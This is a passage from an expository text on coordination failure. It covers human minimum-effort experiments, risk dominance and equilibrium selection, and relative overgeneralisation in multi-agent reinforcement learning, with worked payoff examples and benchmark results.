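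The same decline occurs in groups of four. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2006, Brandts and Cooper (2004) had students play the employees of a firm, who each chose an effort level of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Over the first ten rounds, average effort fell from 20.9 to 8.3, while the average minimum fell only from 6.7 to 5.9. Mostly, then, players who had started high lowered their effort toward the minimum.

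### Getting a stuck group to recover

Brandts and Cooper tested whether money could reverse this. Each employee earned 200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm), where B is a bonus rate the experimenters set. For the first ten rounds, B was 6. An employee who raised their effort from 0 to 10 lost 50 if anyone stayed at 0 and gained only 10 if all three colleagues also moved to 10. The move was worth making only if each colleague was at least 94% likely to join in. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

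The experimenters then raised B to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the firms. At 14, each colleague needed to be only 71% likely to join in. Of the 38 firms that were stuck at zero and got a raise, 15 had all four employees at maximum effort ten rounds later, and 11 were still at zero. A bigger raise didn't help more. Eight of the 14 firms raised to 8 or 10 recovered fully, compared with only 7 of the 24 raised to 14. Brandts and Cooper have no firm explanation for the weak result at 14. They argue that the raise worked mainly as a signal, because it gave all employees the same moment to increase their effort.

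In the firms where B stayed at 6, the experimenters also stopped the game and announced the rate again, but this raised effort only briefly. Average effort jumped from 9 to 16, but the minimum didn't follow, and within five rounds effort was back where it had been. Recovery also depended on what employees could see. These employees saw all four effort levels after each round, so they noticed when some colleagues had raised their effort. In a related experiment that showed only the minimum, raising the rate produced far fewer recoveries.

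Some of the gains lasted after the bonus ended. When the experimenters cut B from 14 to 10, the average minimum rose. When they cut it back to 6, the average fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Eight of the ten firms in that condition had been above zero before the cut. Four of them kept or regained their level, and the other four declined. The outcome depended on how people reacted to the first colleague who reduced their effort. Firms declined when others reduced their effort in response, and recovered from a dip when the others held steady until that colleague raised their effort again.

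This comparison also helps address Al-Ubaydli's doubt about this whole line of research, that a group may keep choosing low effort because its members are cautious and not because of its history. Brandts and Cooper's employees chose higher effort at a rate of 6 after a spell at 14 than they had at 6 before. Their characters presumably hadn't changed, so their history must account for at least part of the difference.

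A history of good coordination doesn't always protect a group. Van Huyck and his colleagues found that people who had coordinated well in a closely related game quickly dropped to low numbers when they moved to the minimum-effort game. A longer history of poor coordination may also make recovery slightly harder. Firms that waited twenty rounds for the raise recovered a little less than those that waited ten, though the statistical significance of this difference depends on the method used.

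Weber tried instead to prevent large groups from failing. Two people played the minimum-effort game until they were coordinating well, and others then joined, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had watched all the earlier results, and everyone knew this. When these groups reached full size, the minimum was still 7 in three of them and was 3, 4 or 5 in three more. In the other three, it had fallen to 1. The minimum also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve people.

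Growth did not help groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results. All three such sessions were at a minimum of 1 by the time the group had eight members. With so few groups, the statistical evidence is weak if each group counts as one observation, but no earlier experiment of this kind had produced a large group that held at 7. Patience also seems hard to learn. When Weber let participants manage the growth themselves, all four managers expanded too fast and saw the minimum drop. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve people with minimums of 6 and 7.

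Letting people choose whom they interact with also helps them coordinate. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011) reports that groups of any size reached the best equilibrium when members had this choice, and that total welfare was 40% to 60% higher than without it. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave a group or merge with another. Small groups formed around maximum effort, kept their effort high when a member's effort slipped, and grew by winning over doubters. Here the freedom to exit helped coordination because people could leave a bad group and still continue with the task.

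Talking before or during play helps less reliably. Weber's review of earlier work finds that it helps small groups, but that large groups still have trouble coordinating. What people say seems to matter. *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?* (2006) compares executives on an MBA course with undergraduates, each in charge of a group with a history of failure. The executives turned their groups around faster. They were more likely to use the kind of message that also worked best for the undergraduates, but they didn't offer more money or use any special technique.

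### How far the human results carry over to learning agents

People and simple learners seem to slide into the poor outcome in much the same way. Under Weber's rule, a player moves towards whatever would have paid better last time, without needing to understand what other players are thinking. Myung and Romero, in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, used simulated players to predict the effect of raising the cost of effort in the minimum-effort game, and then ran the experiment with people. As predicted, the groups settled at a lower minimum, and they got there faster.

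Brandts and Cooper's learning model did not predict the recovery that followed the raise. They fitted the model to their data from before the raise and then simulated the later rounds. The model combines reinforcement with learning from what other actions would have earned, and it includes a few players who anticipate how others learn. The simulated employees increased their effort slightly when the bonus went up, lost most of the gain in the next round, and eventually fell below their starting level. The real employees kept increasing their effort. Among those in stuck firms who still chose 0 in the first round after the raise, the average choice in the next round was 14.2, compared with 2.6 in the simulation. Tripling the share of simulated players who anticipated how others learn didn't prevent the decline.

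Brandts and Cooper suspect that people who saw their colleagues sharply increase their effort worked out why and decided to help. An independent learner can't do this, because it receives only its own reward. The experiments on how groups fail are therefore a better guide to such learners than those on how groups recover. Language models are an intermediate case, since they can read a payoff table or an announcement, and it would be unwise to assume that they behave like either people or independent learners.

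Deposit insurance can stop a run among people without paying out anything, because they understand the promise, but a learner that knows only its rewards has to receive the payment before it can respond. Suppose an agent in the exit game values staying at 4 and exit at 6, with a learning rate of 0.1, and its partner always exits. If the designer guarantees 10 for staying, the agent has to stay and collect the guarantee four times before it values staying more than exit. Until then, it will stay only when it happens to explore.

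## Risk dominance: why the safer outcome attracts learners

The equilibrium that two independent learners reach depends on how likely each is to stay at the start of training and how reliable a partner must be for staying to be worthwhile.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) uses two criteria to compare equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the exit game, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is "both stay".

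Risk dominance depends on what an agent loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. An agent that exits while its partner stays gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. An agent that stays while its partner exits gets 0 instead of 6, a loss of 6. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 for "both stay" and 6 × 6 = 36 for "both exit", so "both exit" is risk-dominant.

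In a symmetric game like this one, a simpler test is to check which action earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to stay or exit. Staying earns 5 and exit earns 6, so "both exit" is risk-dominant.

The staying threshold of 0.6 is the loss from staying alone divided by the sum of the same two losses, 6/(6 + 4). Exit is risk-dominant whenever the threshold is above one half. If the payoff from exit were 4 instead of 6, the threshold would be 0.4, and "both stay" would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

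The two criteria conflict only if the action with the better equilibrium also has the lower worst-case payoff. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, agents receive 10 if they both choose the first action, 6 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently, so both actions have the same worst case. The first action is the better choice if the partner takes it more than 37.5% of the time. Because this threshold is below 50%, the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

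When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance, because rational players who prefer the same equilibrium can expect each other to choose it, an expectation that learners don't start with.

### Starting points and basins of attraction

An untrained agent with two actions often takes each about half the time. Its partner is then in the situation described by the simple test for risk dominance, and it first learns that exit earns a higher reward on average.

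Two policy gradient learners use the update rule described earlier with a step size of 1. Both start with the same probability of staying, and each row of the table shows how that probability changes.

| Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In the first row, as each agent becomes less reliable, staying becomes a worse choice for the other, and the advantage of exit grows from 1 to 3.7 in three updates. The same feedback helps the agents in the second row, because staying becomes more attractive to each as the other becomes more reliable.

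The set of starting behaviours that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. The two basins can be drawn on a square, with agent 1's probability of staying on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. "Both exit" is the bottom left corner and "both stay" is the top right. The border between the basins runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, bulging towards "both stay" and passing through the point where both probabilities are 0.6. More than half of the square therefore lies in the basin of "both exit".

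If both agents start below 0.6, they end up exiting, and if both start above it, they end up staying. When one starts above 0.6 and the other below, the more reliable agent learns to stay less while the other learns to stay more, and the result depends on which of them crosses 0.6 first. With the same update rule, agents that start at 0.8 and 0.4 end up staying, while agents that start at 0.7 and 0.4 end up exiting. These are average movements, but real learners estimate the slope from random rewards, so luck can carry a pair that starts near the border between the two outcomes across it.

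If the task succeeds only when everyone stays, the basin of "everyone stays" shrinks quickly as the group grows. In a group of five, staying is worthwhile only if p⁴ is above 0.6, where p is the probability that each of an agent's four partners stays. Each partner must therefore stay with a probability of at least 0.88, or 0.94 in a group of ten. When five untrained agents each stay half the time, staying earns each of them only 0.63 on average, so they learn to exit much faster than a pair does. Large groups in the minimum-effort experiments faced a similar problem.

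The difficulty comes from needing every member to stay, not from group size alone. Suppose a group of five succeeds if at least three members stay. An agent that stays then needs only two of its four partners to stay too. If each partner stays half the time, at least two of them stay 69% of the time, so staying earns 6.9 on average and the untrained group learns to stay.

### Counting the mistakes needed to switch

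Agents that keep exploring can sometimes leave an equilibrium. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modeled a finite population in which actions that currently do better become more common, while random "mutations" keep changing some agents' actions. They proved that in large populations playing a symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium lasts over the very long run. If the two actions have the same worst-case payoff, the population settles on the better equilibrium.

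Suppose ten agents play the exit game, and one agent at a time, chosen at random, reconsiders its action. It picks whichever action pays more on average given the share of the group that is staying, but 5% of the time it picks the other by mistake. If exactly 60% are staying, it picks either action with equal probability.

Suppose all ten agents exit. If one stays by mistake, it earns only 1 on average, so it will normally go back to exit when it next reconsiders. The others stop preferring exit only when six agents stay at the same time. If everyone stays to begin with, only four must exit by mistake to reach the same point. Four mistakes close together are much more likely than six, so the group switches from staying to exiting more easily than it switches back.

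In the long run, this group spends 361 times as much time with everyone exiting as with everyone staying. If mistakes happen 1% of the time, the ratio is 9,801. As the mistake rate falls toward zero, the share of time the group spends with everyone exiting approaches 100%. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if its share of the time is above zero in this limit.

The economist H. Peyton Young also published a model in 1993 that favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this kind, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes. Young's agents respond to an incomplete record of past play, so past rounds can take the place of a large population. Suppose two agents in the exit game each remember their partner's last ten actions. If both have been exiting, one must stay by mistake in six of those ten rounds before the other no longer prefers to exit, but if both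 have been staying, four mistaken exits are enough to remove the other's preference for staying.

The result also holds when some mistakes are more likely than others. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, also analyse a choice rule equivalent to Boltzmann exploration, under which agents make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. The long-run outcome then depends on the total payoff that agents give up on the way from one equilibrium to the other. In a large population playing the exit game, they give up 1.8 per member to leave "everyone exits" and 0.8 per member to leave "everyone stays", so exit is still the long-run outcome.

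Exploration helps a single learner find the best action, but noisy independent learners tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán lists this as one of the points where the analogy between games and single-agent learning fails.

### Small differences in information

Agents who reason about each other can reach the same outcome without making any mistakes. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) considered players who are slightly unsure which game they are playing, because the payoffs are drawn at random and each player sees them with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the error approaches zero, repeatedly ruling out inferior actions leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

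To apply this to the exit game, suppose the payoff from exiting is an unknown amount x, and each agent has a private estimate of x. An agent whose estimate is well above 10 exits whatever its partner does, because the payoff from staying is at most 10.

If an agent's estimate is exactly 10, its partner's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, and the partner exits if it is higher. Staying therefore pays at most about 5, so the agent exits too. Agents with estimates just below 10 can then expect at least about half of their possible partners to exit, so they should also exit. Repeating this reasoning lowers the cutoff until it reaches 5, where staying with a partner who stays half the time is worth as much as exiting.

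The same reasoning works upwards from estimates below 0, where staying is always better, and it also stops at 5. Agents therefore stay if their estimate is below 5 and exit if it is above. When x is really 6, both exit, even though both are nearly certain that staying together would give them higher payoffs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) gives an equivalent result for an investment game and notes that Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998.

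Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, also applied this approach to groups in which a safe action pays a fixed amount and a risky one pays more as more members take it. The exit game for groups is an extreme case, since staying pays nothing unless everyone stays. In a group of five, an agent at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the five estimates of x, so the chance that all four partners have lower estimates, and therefore stay, is one in five. The expected payoff from staying is then 2, so the group exits whenever exit pays more than 2. In a group of ten, the cutoff falls to 1 because the chance that all the partners stay is only one in ten.

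Independent learners don't reason through these steps, but training could have a similar effect if the exit payoff varied between rounds and each agent observed it with some error. Agents would first learn to exit when the payoff was very high. That would make staying less rewarding for partners with slightly lower estimates, who would then learn to exit as well.

### Slow switches and different ways of learning

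The argument from rare mistakes is about where a group spends most of its time in the long run, which may come long after any training run ends. The table gives the average number of times that agents in the earlier example must reconsider before the group first reaches the 60% mark, if they make mistakes 5% of the time.

| Group size | Starting with everyone exiting | Starting with everyone staying |
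|---|---|---|
| 10 | 694,000 | 3,140 |
| 20 | 90 billion | 1.1 million |

A group of ten that starts by staying could collapse fairly soon. A group of twenty would probably keep staying through a million decisions, even though exit is the long-run outcome. If it started by exiting, it would in practice never recover. For large groups, the starting point therefore predicts behavior better than stochastic stability does. *Coalitional stochastic stability* credits the economist Glenn Ellison with pointing out in 1993 that the wait for such a switch can be extremely long.

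Ellison replied that switches can happen much faster if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each plays the exit game with the agents on either side. An agent with one staying neighbour and one exiting neighbour earns 5 on average by staying and 6 by exiting, so it exits. If two adjacent agents exit by mistake, each therefore has a reason to keep exiting, and the agents next to them will follow. Two mistakes can lead every agent to exit, however large the ring. Staying can't spread this way, because an agent at the edge of a staying cluster always has one exiting neighbour and so earns more by exiting.

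Changing how often agents make mistakes can also change which equilibrium lasts. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a 1996 proof by Bergin and Lipman that suitably chosen mistake rates can make any stable state the long-run outcome. For example, agents might experiment less when they are doing well. Suppose agents in the group of ten make a mistake once in 100 decisions when most exit, but only once in 10,000 when most stay. The six mistakes needed to leave exit then have a probability of about 10⁻¹², and the four needed to leave staying have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the group now leaves exit more easily.

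Agents that copy successful agents may also reach the better equilibrium. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed this in 1996 for populations whose members meet in random pairs and adopt the action that has just earned the most on average. Two mistakes can be enough to move a population of any size to the better equilibrium. If everyone in the exit game exits except two agents that stay by mistake, those two will sometimes meet each other. Both then get 10 while everyone else gets 6, so the others copy them.

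Going back to exit takes many more mistakes. If two agents in a population of 100 exit and the rest stay, at most two of those who stay get 0 and the others get 10, so staying still earns far more on average. But independent learners can't use this route because they don't see what other agents earn.

### Agents with different attitudes to risk

So far, agents have compared average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang instead let them value an uncertain payoff R at

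(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where E means the average over possible outcomes and β measures the agent's attitude to risk. When β is positive, the agent gives extra weight to high payoffs and is risk-seeking. When β is negative, low payoffs count for more and the agent is risk-averse. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average.

With this formula, the staying threshold in the exit game becomes (e^(6β) − 1)/(e^(10β) − 1).

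| β | Value of an even chance of 10 or 0 | Staying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.8 | 71% |
| 0 | 5.0 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 48% |

The threshold falls below one half once β exceeds about 0.082. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang prove that, in a large enough population with equally likely mistakes, the long-run outcome changes from exit to staying at this point, though the switch may come at a different β under Boltzmann exploration. They also show that if one equilibrium has a higher payoff and is safer in the worst case, it is the long-run outcome whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

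In all these cases, every agent has the same attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, show that a population with mixed attitudes can do worse than it would at either equilibrium. In one example, a risky action yields 4 if the partner also takes it and 0 otherwise. A safe action yields 3 if the partner takes the risky action and 2 if the partner also plays safe. Of 100 agents, 30 are strongly risk-seeking and take the risky action if more than about 2% of the population does. The other 70 are risk-averse and take it only if more than about 88% does.

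In the long run, the 30 take the risky action and the 70 take the safe one. The average payoff in this split is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone is safe and 4 if everyone takes the risk. Three mistakes can move the population from "everyone is safe" to the split, which is then hard to leave. Going back takes 28 mistakes, and reaching "everyone takes the risk" takes 58.

This split is an equilibrium only by the agents' own valuations. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the game with ordinary average payoffs, because the risk-seekers earn 1.2 on average and could earn 2.3 by switching to the safe action. All 100 agents would prefer that everyone take the risk, even by their own valuations.

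Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang also ask how many agents a designer would need to change to reach that better outcome. If all 100 agents are initially neutral about risk, making 34 of them strongly risk-seeking is enough. The 34 readily take the risky action, and 33 more mistakes then bring the rest over, while undoing the better outcome takes 34. Changing only 20 agents would make matters worse, producing the split and lowering the average payoff below 2. A designer who could only add new risk-seeking agents, rather than change existing ones, would need 51. They do not estimate how long any of these changes would take.

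### Whether the safer outcome is a reasonable choice

An agent that knows nothing about its partner has good reason to exit, and so does a member of a large group in which one departure ruins the task. Once an agent knows how reliable its partner is, exiting is better only if the partner exits more than 40% of the time.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents gain and lose by being cautious in a stag hunt that unfolds over time. Two agents move around a nine-by-nine grid for 75 steps, pick up a stag or a hare, and then meet to collect a payoff. If both bring stags, each agent gets 4, and if both bring hares, each gets 2. If they bring different animals, the one with the stag gets 0 and the one with the hare gets 2. Hares are close to where the agents start, while stags are in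 the corners. After each meeting the agents start again, so they can score several times in an episode.

After 5,000 training episodes, the less risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the more risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time. The hare hunters kept a larger share of their original return than the stag hunters, whose returns fell sharply as the interference increased. But a pair that starts at 60 can lose half its return and still earn more than a pair that keeps all of its 20, so keeping a larger share does not show that the more risk-averse pairs did better overall.

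The experiment does not test whether risk dominance alone draws learners to the safer outcome. If the partner brings a stag with probability p, stag pays 4p on average in a single meeting and hare pays 2. The two payoffs are equal at p = 50%, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, although Gonzales and colleagues call hare risk-dominant. Two comparison methods without risk aversion learned to hunt stag. The results come from a single training seed, so another run might turn out differently. The paper's formula makes agents more risk-averse as its parameter τ rises, but in its account of the experiments, low τ means more risk aversion. The description here follows the account of the experiments.

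Cautious learners may not have to give up the better outcome in every task. Gonzales and colleagues also trained pairs in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup. Pairs with different attitudes to risk earned similar returns when both partners behaved normally. When one partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse pairs kept 60% to 80% of their return, while less risk-averse pairs and those trained without risk aversion kept less than 40%.

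In the exit game, exiting protects an agent from an unreliable partner, but when both agents exit, each receives 4 less per round than if both had stayed. That loss may be worth accepting when the partner is a stranger or a machine that often breaks down. It is harder to justify when two agents have trained together and each exits only because the other learned to. Exit is then each agent's best reply, but it protects them from unreliability that their own training produced.

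## Relative overgeneralisation: judging an action by partners who are still learning

An independent learner scores each action by the average reward that followed it, and that average depends on what its partner did. In the exit game, the learner's estimate for staying settles near 5 if its partner stays half the time, although the reward for staying is 10 when the partner always stays.

In symbols, the estimate for action a approaches

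Q(a) = Σ π(b) r(a, b)

where r(a, b) is the reward when the agent takes action a and its partner takes b, π(b) is the share of rounds in which the partner takes b, and the sum runs over all the partner's actions. An action that pays well only alongside one partner action gets a low score for as long as the partner rarely takes that action. The learner then prefers an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that does best with the right one. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the idea to 2004 work by Wiegand on algorithms that evolve the parts of a solution separately and score each part by combining it with others.

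### The climbing game

The standard example is the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the cell for that pair of actions.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents choosing a is the best outcome and an equilibrium. Both choosing b is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. Both choosing c isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

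Suppose agent 2 is untrained and picks each of its three actions equally often. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) calculates that agent 1's average reward is then −6.33 for action a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. If agent 1 is equally random, agent 2 averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore learn to choose c and avoid a, even though they would each receive 11 if both chose a.

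They don't stay at c. The next table shows how the average rewards change as behaviour changes, assuming that a trained partner takes its favourite action 98% of the time and each of the others 1%.

| Stage | Average from a | Average from b | Average from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, when agent 2 is untrained | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Agent 1, when agent 2 has settled on c | −0.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Agent 2, when agent 1 has moved to b | −29.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

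Once agent 2 reliably chooses c, agent 1 does better with b. Once agent 1 reliably chooses b, agent 2 does better with b too, and the pair's payoff has risen from 5 to 6 to 7. Claus and Boutilier saw the same path in a run of 2,500 rounds using Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that started at 10,000 and was slowly reduced. The agents remained at the outcome worth 7.

An agent can take each step only once its partner is predictable. For agent 1, b does better on average than c only when agent 2 chooses c more than 92% of the time, assuming agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between a and b. The agents therefore have to explore less before they can begin to climb.

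Action a looks even worse after the climb, because an agent that tries it now almost always gets −30. If agent 2 chose only between a and b, it would have to choose a more than 73% of the time for a to be agent 1's best action.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier used a second game to test how the size of the penalty for failing to match affects learning. The penalty k is zero or negative.

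| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

With a partner who chooses at random, a and c each average (10 + k)/3, while b averages 2/3. Action b therefore looks best whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30, and Claus and Boutilier describe convergence to "both choose b", worth 2, as virtually assured. They ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties and found that agents more often reached one of the outcomes worth 10 as k approached zero.

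The change is gradual because early rewards depend partly on luck. At k = −10, a and c average 0, only slightly less than b, so a few lucky rounds can put either one ahead of b. At this penalty, learners with ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes reached 10 and sometimes 2.

The penalty k makes the best outcome's actions look worse to agents that haven't learned to coordinate yet. It doesn't change the value of that outcome, because a pair that already coordinates on a never receives the penalty.

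### Why tracking the partner's actions did not help

Joint-action learners can learn that both agents choosing a gives a reward of 11 in the climbing game. Even so, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners and independent learners showed the same general pattern in the penalty game.

As in the exit game, a joint-action learner weights these values by its partner's past behaviour. Against a random partner, that gives (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 for action a, the same average an independent learner reaches. The extra information could help only if the learner used a different rule for choosing actions, which Claus and Boutilier went on to try.

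Counting the partner's past actions can even slow the agents down. Suppose agent 1 chooses c 500 times and then switches permanently to b. Agent 2 expects to do better with b only if it believes that agent 1 chooses b more than five times in six, so it needs to see 2,500 rounds of b before it follows. Claus and Boutilier report that relying only on recent rounds helped in their first experiments.

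Seeing the partner's choice before acting is more useful than recording it afterwards. In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) built a version of the climbing game in which two simulated firefighters move around a grid and each make one irreversible choice that determines how well they fight a fire. They tested deep Q-learners modified to give less weight to bad outcomes. These agents mostly learned the better joint behaviour when they could watch each other choose, but settled on worse outcomes when they could not.

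### Risk dominance, noise and exploration

Risk dominance also depends on an action's average reward against an uncertain partner, but it assumes the partner chooses each action 50 per cent of the time. In relative overgeneralisation, the average depends on how often the partner currently chooses each action, which changes as the partner learns. The two calculations are identical for two untrained agents in the exit game, because each agent chooses each action half the time.

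They can give opposite answers when agents have more than two actions. Without action c, the climbing game would have only the payoffs 11, 7 and −30. Against a partner equally likely to choose a or b, a would average −9.5 and b −11.5. "Both choose a" would then be risk-dominant as well as best, and untrained learners would tend towards it. Adding c is enough to send them to the poor equilibrium instead, even though c is not part of "both choose a" or "both choose b".

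Large penalties aren't necessary either. In an example from Wei and Luke, both agents get 10 if both choose a and 0 if only one does. They get 5 if both choose b, 7 if both choose c, and 6 if one chooses b and the other c. Against a random partner, a averages 3.3, b 3.7 and c 4.3, so the agents tend towards c. If a and c were the only actions, a would average 5 and c 3.5. Action c has the higher average in the full game because it earns 6 when the partner chooses b, while a earns 0.

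Relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent in shared-reward games, unlike in the exit game. Wei and Luke suggest that researchers paid it little attention because their test problems had so few actions.

Noise in the environment can also mislead a learner, but for a different reason. Matignon and colleagues discuss a version of the climbing game in which the agents receive 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose b. If agent 2 chooses b and gets 0, it can't tell whether agent 1 chose c or the draw was unlucky. The draws average out with more experience because they don't depend on what the agents have learned. More experience doesn't correct the low estimate for a, because the partner also learns to avoid a. Learners also fail in the original climbing game, where rewards aren't random.

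The distinction affects whether a remedy works. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes relative overgeneralisation as adapting too cautiously to partners' noisy behaviour. Optimistic, lenient and hysteretic learning all counter it by giving bad outcomes less weight. A learner that judged actions only by the best reward it had seen would correctly choose action a in the original game, but would choose action b in the noisy one because b occasionally gives a reward of 14.

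Partners' exploration can also make rewards misleading. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. But in the climbing game, exploration has a limited effect once the partner has learned the right action. If agent 2 has settled on action a and picks at random 10% of the time, a still averages 9.3 for agent 1 and remains its best action by far. If agent 2 has learned nothing, a averages −6.3. A partner's exploration and its lack of learning overlap as problems early in training, when nearly everything it does is exploration.

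### The same failure in deep learning

Neural networks let agents handle much larger tasks, but the usual training methods still judge an action by what teammates currently do. In policy gradient methods with a baseline, an action's advantage is its reward minus the agent's average reward, and training makes actions with a negative advantage less likely. When both agents choose at random in the climbing game, the average reward is −3.4. For agent 1, action a has an advantage of −2.9 and c has one of +5.1, so training immediately discourages a, the best action. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, point out that such a negative advantage comes from the teammates' behaviour, not from a fault in the action.

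*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) gives the same explanation for the drift to the safer outcome in a stag hunt. It adds that designers often reward randomness to encourage exploration, which can keep early behaviour close to uniform.

Value-factorising methods train agents together but let each act alone afterwards. They estimate the value of a joint action by combining one number from each agent. The simplest, VDN, adds the numbers. If VDN fits its sums to all nine rewards of the climbing game with equal weight, it values "both choose a" at −9.2 and "both choose c" at 8.8, although the true rewards are 11 and 5. This happens because no sum can represent an action that is excellent with one partner action and disastrous with another.

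QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function that never lowers the joint value when one agent's number rises. An agent's ranking of its actions therefore can't reverse when its partner acts differently. The climbing game requires such a reversal, because agent 1 should answer a with a and b with b. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) tested QMIX and a later method, QPLEX, on a game with this property, and neither represented the game's true rewards.

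*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine deep learning methods on the climbing and penalty games. Each episode had 25 rounds, so the best possible total was 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. The table shows each method's highest average over five runs, rounded to whole numbers.

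| Method | Type | Climbing | Penalty, k = 0 | Penalty, k from −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Independent Q-learning | 195 | 250 | 50 |
| IA2C, IPPO | Independent policy gradient | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| MAA2C, MAPPO | Jointly trained policy gradient | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| COMA | Jointly trained policy gradient | 185 | 250 | 50 |
| MADDPG | Jointly trained policy gradient | 170 | 250 | 50 |
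| VDN, QMIX | Value factorisation | 175 | 250 | 50 |

A total of 175 is 7 per round, the reward at the climbing game's poor equilibrium, and a total of 50 in the penalty game is 2 per round. Every method found the best outcome when there was no penalty, and none did at −25 or lower, which fits the calculated threshold of −8. In the climbing game, the runs of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX varied more than the averages suggest, and some must have found the reward of 11, because no other outcome has a reward above 7.

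Two years later, Christianos and colleagues got a different result for the penalty game. MAA2C and MAPPO reached the best outcome at k = −100, though both still settled on worse outcomes in the climbing game. The agents had separate networks in these experiments but shared one in the experiments above, which may explain the difference. The evidence that policy gradients fail is stronger for the climbing game than for the penalty game.

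Christianos and colleagues also tested a multi-step task in which two agents on a grid get +1 if they collect a food item together and −0.6 for a failed attempt. Even when both agents are beside the food, an untrained partner choosing evenly among its five actions joins an attempt one time in five, so an attempt earns −0.28 on average. Seven existing methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and QPLEX, ended with returns no better than about zero, which agents can get by never trying.

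Later factorising methods relax the restrictions of VDN and QMIX, with mixed success. One of them, WQMIX, is a version of QMIX that gives less weight to errors about inferior joint actions. Shi and Peng (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Relative Overgeneralization*, found that WQMIX and another method, QPLEX, overcome relative overgeneralisation to some extent but still fail when it is severe. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN and QMIX solved a simple matrix game but failed in two that penalised uncoordinated actions, while two weighted versions of QMIX succeeded in all three.

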